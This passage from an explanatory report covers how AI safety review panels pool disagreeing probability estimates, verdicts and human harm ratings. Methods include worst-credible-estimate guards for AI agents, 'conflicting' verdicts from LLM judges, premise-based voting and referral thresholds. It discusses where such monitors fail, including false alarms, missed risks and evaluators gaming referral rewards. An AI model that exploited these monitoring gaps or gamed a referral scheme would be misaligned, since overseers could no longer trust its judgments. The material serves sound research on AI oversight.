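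We can't combine the 18 estimates of 10% or more into one probability without knowing how much the risks overlap. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If they overlapped as much as possible, it would be 21.5%, the highest single estimate. Saeri and colleagues warn that they didn't ask about this joint probability and that the outcomes are probably correlated.

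### When experts disagree about whether a measure helps

Policymakers often care more about whether a measure would reduce a risk than about the level of the risk. Saeri and colleagues also asked experts about a future in which governments and organizations make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks. The mean estimated chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, and the expected severity of all 24 risks fell. But each expert could imagine a different set of policies, and presumably chose ones that would work, whereas a specific proposal can backfire, for example by pushing dangerous research into places with less oversight.

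Suppose five experts estimate how a proposed rule would change the probability of a catastrophe, and their answers are −2, −1, −1, 0 and +8 percentage points. The rule appears to help if we use the median, which is −1, but to do harm if we use the mean, which is +0.8. Dropping the highest and lowest answers and averaging the rest gives −0.67, so the rule again appears to help.

If the experts deserve equal trust and the goal is to reduce the expected number of catastrophes, the mean is the right figure and the panel should reject the rule. But the decision depends heavily on how much trust the dissenter deserves. The other four average −1, so if the dissenter has weight w, the pooled change is

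8w − (1 − w) = 9w − 1

This is zero when w is 1/9, or about 11%, so the panel can ask whether it thinks the dissenter's account has more or less than an 11% chance of being right. This question is more useful than whether to use a mean or a median, because evidence about the dissenter's reasoning can help answer it.

Pooling the level of risk before and after the measure can reverse the answer. Suppose the same five experts give these probabilities:

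| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 | Mean | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the rule | 3% | 2% | 2% | 1% | 40% | 9.6% | 3.7% |
| With the rule | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 48% | 10.4% | 2.4% |
| Change in percentage points | −2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | +8 | +0.8 | −1.3 |

The geometric pool responds to proportional changes in the odds. Lowering an estimate from 3% to 1% therefore counts more than three times as much as raising one from 40% to 48%, although the second change adds four times as many expected catastrophes as the first removes. To choose between measures, panels should collect each expert's estimates with and without each measure, subtract them and average the differences. An expert's general pessimism then cancels out, and only the change they expect from the measure affects the result.

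Counting how many experts expect an improvement isn't enough to estimate risk, because a majority expecting modest benefits could coexist with a minority expecting disaster. In a survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. These percentages show which way people lean, but not how severe they think the harms could be.

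### Using the worst credible estimate

A panel that fears missing a harm could act on the highest probability of harm that anyone gives, but then one unreasonable evaluator could block any action. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose taking the highest estimate among sufficiently credible hypotheses. They start from a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, one of which is correct. If the correct member is in the minority, an average can understate the danger, while the highest estimate is always at least as high as the correct member's.

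Their method gives each theory a prior probability and updates it as data arrive, so theories that predict events well gain credibility. In the simplest version, the panel multiplies each theory's current credibility by the probability of harm it predicts, then uses the probability of harm predicted by the theory with the largest product. If the observations are independent and come from an unchanging process, this probability will eventually be at least as high as the true probability of harm, though nobody can say in advance how much data that will take.

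A second version drops the assumption about the data. It ranks theories from most to least credible and keeps a theory if its credibility is at least a fraction α of the combined credibility of itself and all the theories above it. The panel then acts on the highest probability of harm among the theories it has kept. Suppose five theories predict Panel B's probabilities:

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 | Theory 4 | Theory 5 |
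|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | 50% | 25% | 15% | 8% | 2% |
| Probability of harm | 2% | 2% | 5% | 5% | 90% |

The credibility-weighted average is 4.5%, so a panel with a 10% limit would allow the action. If α is 1%, Theory 5 is included because it has 2% of the total credibility, and its 90% estimate stops the action. If α is 5%, Theory 5 is excluded, the highest remaining estimate is 5%, and the action goes ahead. The choice of α therefore determines how credible a theory must be for its estimate alone to stop the action.

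The guarantee holds because misleading data is unlikely to lower the true theory's credibility very far. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, that credibility never falls below δ times the theory's prior. If α is smaller than that, the true theory always stays on the list, so the highest estimate on the list is never below the true probability of harm. For example, if the true theory had a prior of 20% and α is just under 1%, the bound holds at all times with a probability of at least 95%.

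This guarantee can require a very small α when there are many theories. If the true theory had a prior of one in a million, a 95% guarantee would require an α below one in 20 million, which would keep some very implausible theories on the list. The guarantee also requires the true theory to be among the candidates from the start. If all the theories leave out the same risk, the highest estimate can still be far too low.

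Bengio and colleagues tested the worst-credible rule in a simulated game. An agent chose repeatedly among ten actions with uncertain rewards, for up to 25 turns, and the game ended in an explosion if a reward passed a certain level. When α was close to 0, the rule blocked almost every action, so explosions were few but rewards were low. When α was close to 1, it blocked few actions, and explosions were common. At values in between, it performed much like a rule that averaged the theories' probabilities, sometimes with less reward and more explosions, and sometimes the reverse. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the worst-credible rule is generally better than averaging, though the rule offers a guarantee that averaging lacks.

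The total risk can be high even when each action's risk is estimated perfectly. In the same game, a rule that used the true probabilities and accepted up to a 10% risk on each turn still allowed many explosions. Taking a 10% risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion. A panel that reviews a long series of actions needs to set a risk limit for the whole series and divide it among the actions.

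Bengio and colleagues leave open how to limit excessive caution. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions, so false alarms might never stop. As one remedy, they suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour for the agent.

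## Reporting the conflict and referring the decision

The rules described so far, including taking the worst credible estimate, reduce a panel's disagreement to a single number. A panel can instead report the disagreement as a range, a full list of judgments, or a verdict of "conflicting". It can also refer the case to another reviewer. A minority's report of harm then stays visible, but the panel still needs a second rule for deciding what to do about it.

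### Ranges and sets of probabilities

Elkin and Pettigrew describe two ways to pool probabilities into a set. The simpler one keeps each evaluator's probability, so Panel B's result is 2%, 5% and 90%. The other also includes every weighted average of these, which gives the whole range from 2% to 90%. Panel A's scores range from −6 to +3.

Unlike the linear pool, a set of probabilities is the same whether the evaluators update before or after pooling. In the earlier example of an unexpected network connection, the probability of a leak ranges from 10% to 90% in either order.

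But a panel can't decide whether to act from a range alone. Elkin and Pettigrew suggest that a group should buy or sell a bet only at a price that all its members accept. Panel B would pay at most $2 for a ticket worth $100 if serious harm occurs, and would sell one for no less than $90. It wouldn't trade at any price in between. A review panel can't abstain like this, because not acting is also a choice.

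Suppose Panel B's action is worth +10 if it is harmless and −100 if it causes serious harm, and a reviewer could find out which at a small loss in value. The table shows each option's expected value at each of the panel's probabilities.

| Option | At 2% | At 5% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | +7.8 | +4.5 | −89 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Review first, at a cost of 0.5 | +9.3 | +9.0 | +0.5 |
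| Review first, at a cost of 3 | +6.8 | +6.5 | −2 |

A cautious rule called gamma-maximin picks the option with the best worst case. Without a reviewer, it stops the action, because the worst case is 0 for stopping and −89 for going ahead. It gives the same decision on Panel A's scores as taking the minimum does. A weaker rule, maximality, excludes an option only if some other option is better at every probability in the set. It excludes neither going ahead nor stopping, so Panel B would still have no decision.

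A review with a small penalty is better than both other options at all three probabilities, so both rules select it. Evaluators who disagree completely about an action can therefore agree that someone should check it. This agreement disappears if the review has a penalty of 3. Maximality then leaves all three options open, and gamma-maximin selects stopping the action.

The range has other weaknesses. It is the same whether one or four of five evaluators say 90%, and adding evaluators can only widen it. Elkin and Pettigrew warn that an expert who knows how the group pools can submit an extreme probability and stretch the range to, say, 1% to 99%. Neither kind of set lets the group give that expert less weight. Elkin and Pettigrew also cite proofs that no scoring rule for sets has the properties that make the Brier score a fair test of single probabilities, so a panel that wants to track its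 accuracy should keep its members' individual forecasts.

Reporting the full list of judgments fixes the first weakness. A decision-maker learns much more from "Four of five say 5% or less, and one says 90%" than from "2% to 90%", especially if the report includes the dissenter's reason.

### A verdict of "conflicting"

A panel can also add "conflicting" to its possible verdicts. Panel A could return this verdict whenever there is at least one score on each side of zero. Panel B would first need a threshold, such as 10%, and could return the verdict when one estimate is above it and another is below. The label matters less than what happens to the action afterward. If a conflicting action is stopped, the rule is a single-evaluator veto, and if it goes ahead, the report of harm has no effect.

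*Cherry-pick Override* tested whether language models use such a verdict when they should. Three models judged 285 factual claims and could answer "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "insufficient". The dataset's label for 150 of the claims was "conflicting". A majority vote wrongly took a side on 28 of these, and in nearly half of those cases the majority outvoted a model that had declined to take a side. An alternative rule took a side only if no model answered "conflicting".

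| | Majority vote | Take a side only if no judge reports conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting claims labelled "conflicting" (recall) | 77.3% | 89.3% |
| Conflicting claims on which the panel took a side | 18.7% | 10.0% |
| One-sided claims judged correctly (accuracy) | 78% | 67% |
| All claims on which the panel took a side | 39.6% | 30.5% |

The stricter rule took a side on 26 fewer claims. The majority had been wrong on 15 of those and right on 11. But the sample overstates the stricter rule's benefit, because more than half of the sampled claims were conflicting, compared with 38 of the 500 in the dataset's development set. At the development set's rate, the stricter rule would withhold about 47 correct verdicts for every 500 claims and prevent fewer than ten wrong ones.

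Confidence was a poor substitute for a conflict verdict. The panel's average confidence was 90% when it wrongly took a side on a conflicting claim and 93% when it correctly took a side on a one-sided claim. It rejected "face masks cause hypoxia" with 96% confidence, although the evidence included a caveat about lung patients who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel that refers only low-confidence cases would not have referred this claim.

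Newer models, judging alone, took a side on 21% to 48% of the conflicting claims when their instructions defined "conflicting" in detail and gave three worked examples. When the instructions only named the four verdicts, the figure was 59% to 64%, so a panel's instructions should spell out when to report a conflict.

The models often detected the conflict when the experimenter asked, in a separate session, only whether the evidence pointed both ways. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. They seldom answered yes for claims on which they had correctly taken a side (8% and 12%). A panel could therefore ask about the evidence separately and refer a case when the answer doesn't fit the verdict.

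Cases labeled "conflicting" and "insufficient" also need different kinds of referral. More research may resolve a case with too little evidence, but when there is already strong evidence on both sides, someone has to weigh it.

### When a majority accepts the reasons but not the conclusion

A panel can contradict itself even when each of its members is consistent. Suppose an action is harmful only if it releases a dangerous capability and someone will misuse that capability. Seven evaluators vote:

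| | Capability is dangerous | Someone will misuse it | Action is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators 1, 2 and 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluators 4 and 5 | Yes | No | No |
| Evaluators 6 and 7 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes (5–2) | Yes (5–2) | No (4–3) |

This is the doctrinal paradox, or discursive dilemma. The panel stops the action if it votes on the premises and derives the conclusion from them, but allows it if it votes on the conclusion directly. Supporters of a direct vote can point out that no majority accepts both premises, since the two 5–2 majorities are not the same five people. Supporters of premise-based voting can reply that the four evaluators who allow the action do so for incompatible reasons.

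The more reliable procedure depends on how good the evaluators are. Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger (2009), in *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation*, assume that each evaluator independently judges each premise correctly with probability p. If the action is harmful, an evaluator has to get both premises right to report harm, which happens with probability p². A large panel that votes on the conclusion will therefore detect the harm only if p² is above 0.5, so p must be above 0.707. If it votes on the premises, p only has to be above 0.5. In both cases, a large panel will correctly clear a harmless action.

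Smaller panels involve a trade-off. The next table applies the same model to seven evaluators who are right about each premise 65% of the time.

| Procedure | Harms caught | False alarm, one premise true | False alarm, neither premise true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each premise | 64% | 16% | 4% |
| Majority vote on the conclusion | 33% | 5% | 0.6% |
| Three harm reports on the conclusion | 63% | 20% | 4% |

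If each premise is true half the time, the two majority procedures give the right answer about equally often (82% and 81%), but the vote on premises catches nearly twice as many harms. Most of this advantage comes from stopping actions more readily. A vote on the conclusion that requires only three harm reports instead of four catches almost as many harms, though with somewhat more false alarms.

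Hartmann and colleagues recommend voting on the premises, except in small panels of barely competent evaluators, where voting on the conclusion can do better. With 11 evaluators, voting on the premises came close to the best result possible for someone who knew exactly how reliable the evaluators were. It also remained the better choice when a wrong "yes" counted as twice as bad as a wrong "no". These results come from calculations and simulations that assume evaluators make mostly independent mistakes.

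Voting on premises can be less cautious than voting on the conclusion. Suppose an action is harmful if it leaks data or corrupts files. Two evaluators expect only a leak, two expect only corruption and three expect neither. The panel rejects each premise 5–2 and so allows the action, although four of the seven evaluators consider it harmful. When any one of several hazards is enough to make an action harmful, the panel should vote on the conclusion or use a lower threshold for each hazard.

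Asking evaluators for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers removes most of the paradox. Suppose each "yes" in the first table means 80% and each "no" means 20%, and every evaluator treats the premises as independent. The average probability of harm is 37%. Averaging the probabilities for each premise and then multiplying those averages gives 40%. Either figure is high enough to stop the action under any reasonable limit for a serious harm.

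### When human raters disagree about harm

Companies often use people's ratings to teach AI systems what is harmful, and they usually reduce several ratings to a majority label. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) shows how much disagreement this can hide. In the study, 104 raters in the United States each judged the same 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. About 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". On 30% of the conversations, a safety expert said "unsafe" but the majority of raters said "safe". The opposite happened on only 4%.

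The experts were applying their own company's rules, so their labels aren't necessarily right. But if those labels are the standard, a majority vote produces far more missed harms than false alarms, and a lower threshold would match them more closely.

The problem is worse when a harm is visible mainly to a small group. *When the Majority Is Wrong*, a 2023 paper discussed in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), argues that the majority can be systematically wrong about a statement that targets a group few raters belong to. If one person in ten belongs to that group, 59% of randomly chosen panels of five will have no member of it. Letting any single evaluator veto an action doesn't solve this, because those panels have no one from the group to report the harm.

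For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 raters across 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity. They collected 20 to 30 or more ratings for each of 1,000 AI-generated images, many of them chosen because earlier raters had disagreed. Agreement was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A Black rater gave a higher harm score than a White rater with a probability of 0.57, and a woman gave a higher score than a man with a probability of 0.55. These differences are real but small, so a rater's group is a weak predictor of how that person will rate an image.

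Those probabilities come from asking raters how harmful they themselves found an image. When raters judged how harmful others would find it, the probabilities fell to 0.53 and 0.52. A panel that wants to hear about harms to particular groups should therefore ask people for their own view.

One remedy is to train a model of each rater instead of a model of the majority. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) describes "jury learning", in which a developer chooses the make-up of a jury and the system predicts how its members would judge something. This makes explicit whose standard counts, but someone still has to choose the jury and a rule for combining its votes.

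Oesterling and colleagues used the DICES ratings to learn simple rules that predict what each group labels unsafe. Most groups had rules that picked out conversations they considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. For instance, college-educated raters objected when a chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which could pass for medical advice, while less educated raters didn't. Oesterling and colleagues propose adding the rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's, which in effect gives each of those groups a veto, but they didn't measure how many false alarms this would cause.

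Clarifying the instructions would settle some of the disagreements without a vote. For example, raters split over whether a chatbot that changed the subject had responded safely, because the instructions didn't cover this case.

Losing minority ratings can also change what a model learns. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected toxicity ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, then trained seven language models on them in five ways.

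| Ratings used in training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings | 0.242 |
| Average rating | 0.229 |
| Majority rating | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is useful information. The table supports a narrower claim, that majority voting hurts performance, because averaging did nearly as well as keeping every rating. Majority voting ignores how far the minority's ratings are from the majority's. Requiring full agreement also did poorly, but this may be mainly due to a lack of data, since raters differed on 85% of the answers. The comparison measured only toxicity, so the models could have become less toxic by becoming less useful.

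These datasets may still miss many hard cases. *PluriHarms* (2026), a newer benchmark, focuses on prompts that people are likely to disagree about. According to the PluriHarms paper, DICES doesn't do this systematically.

### The cost of referral and where to set the threshold

Referral takes time and money. In the DICES study, the median rating took two minutes, so 104 ratings of one conversation took about three and a half hours of work. Rastogi and colleagues paid $22.50 for about 50 ratings, so 25 opinions on one image cost about $11. A specialist would cost far more. Delay can be worse than the labor or the expense, for example when a patient needs treatment now.

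To set a threshold, a panel can compare the expected losses. Let L be the loss if a harmful action goes ahead, B the benefit lost if a harmless action is stopped, c the full cost of a review, including delay, and p the pooled probability of harm. Going ahead loses pL on average, stopping loses (1 − p)B, and a reviewer who always finds the right answer costs c. Referral is best when c is smaller than both other losses:

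c/L < p < 1 − c/B

With L = 100, B = 10 and c = 3, the panel should refer actions with a probability of harm between 3% and 70%. Panel B's action falls in this range under both the linear pool (20.8%) and the geometric pool (9.2%). With the same L and B, the panel should refer nothing if a review costs more than about 9.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If a reviewer misses a share m of harms and wrongly stops a share f of harmless actions, referral is best when

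(c + fB)/(L(1 − m) + fB) < p < (B(1 − f) − c)/(B(1 − f) + mL)

With both error rates at 10%, the range for referral shrinks from 3–70% to about 4–32%. Above 32%, stopping the action is better than referring it for a review that might wrongly allow it.

Signed scores lead to a similar rule. If each of Panel A's scores is equally likely to be right, going ahead is worth +0.4 on average. A perfect reviewer would allow the action in the four favourable cases and stop it in the fifth, for an average of (3 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 0)/5 = 1.6, so the review is worth up to 1.2 points. In general, a review is worth at most the smaller of the positive total and the negative total (ignoring the minus sign), divided by the number of evaluators.

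When reviewers are scarce, a panel should rank cases by this value rather than by how evenly the votes split. Scores of +0.5, +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5 are a 3–2 split, but reviewing that action is worth only 0.2 points, so Panel A's 4–1 split deserves review much sooner.

Evaluators may also learn to avoid giving verdicts. Suppose they earn 1 point for a correct verdict, nothing for a wrong one and r points for referring the case. An evaluator who wants the most points will give a verdict only when they think its probability of being correct is greater than r. If r is zero, as it is when only correct verdicts earn points, they will never refer a case. If r is 0.95, they will refer almost every difficult case.

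A low rate of wrong verdicts can therefore be misleading. Of the four newer judges in *Cherry-pick Override*, Mistral Small 4 took a side on the fewest conflicting claims, but it also reported a conflict on 18% of the one-sided claims, more than any other judge. A panel can check for this by mixing in clear cases with known answers and counting how many each evaluator refers.

Because evaluators can make the same mistakes, the panel should also refer some unanimous approvals. If it picks these at random, they will show how often the evaluators all miss a harm.
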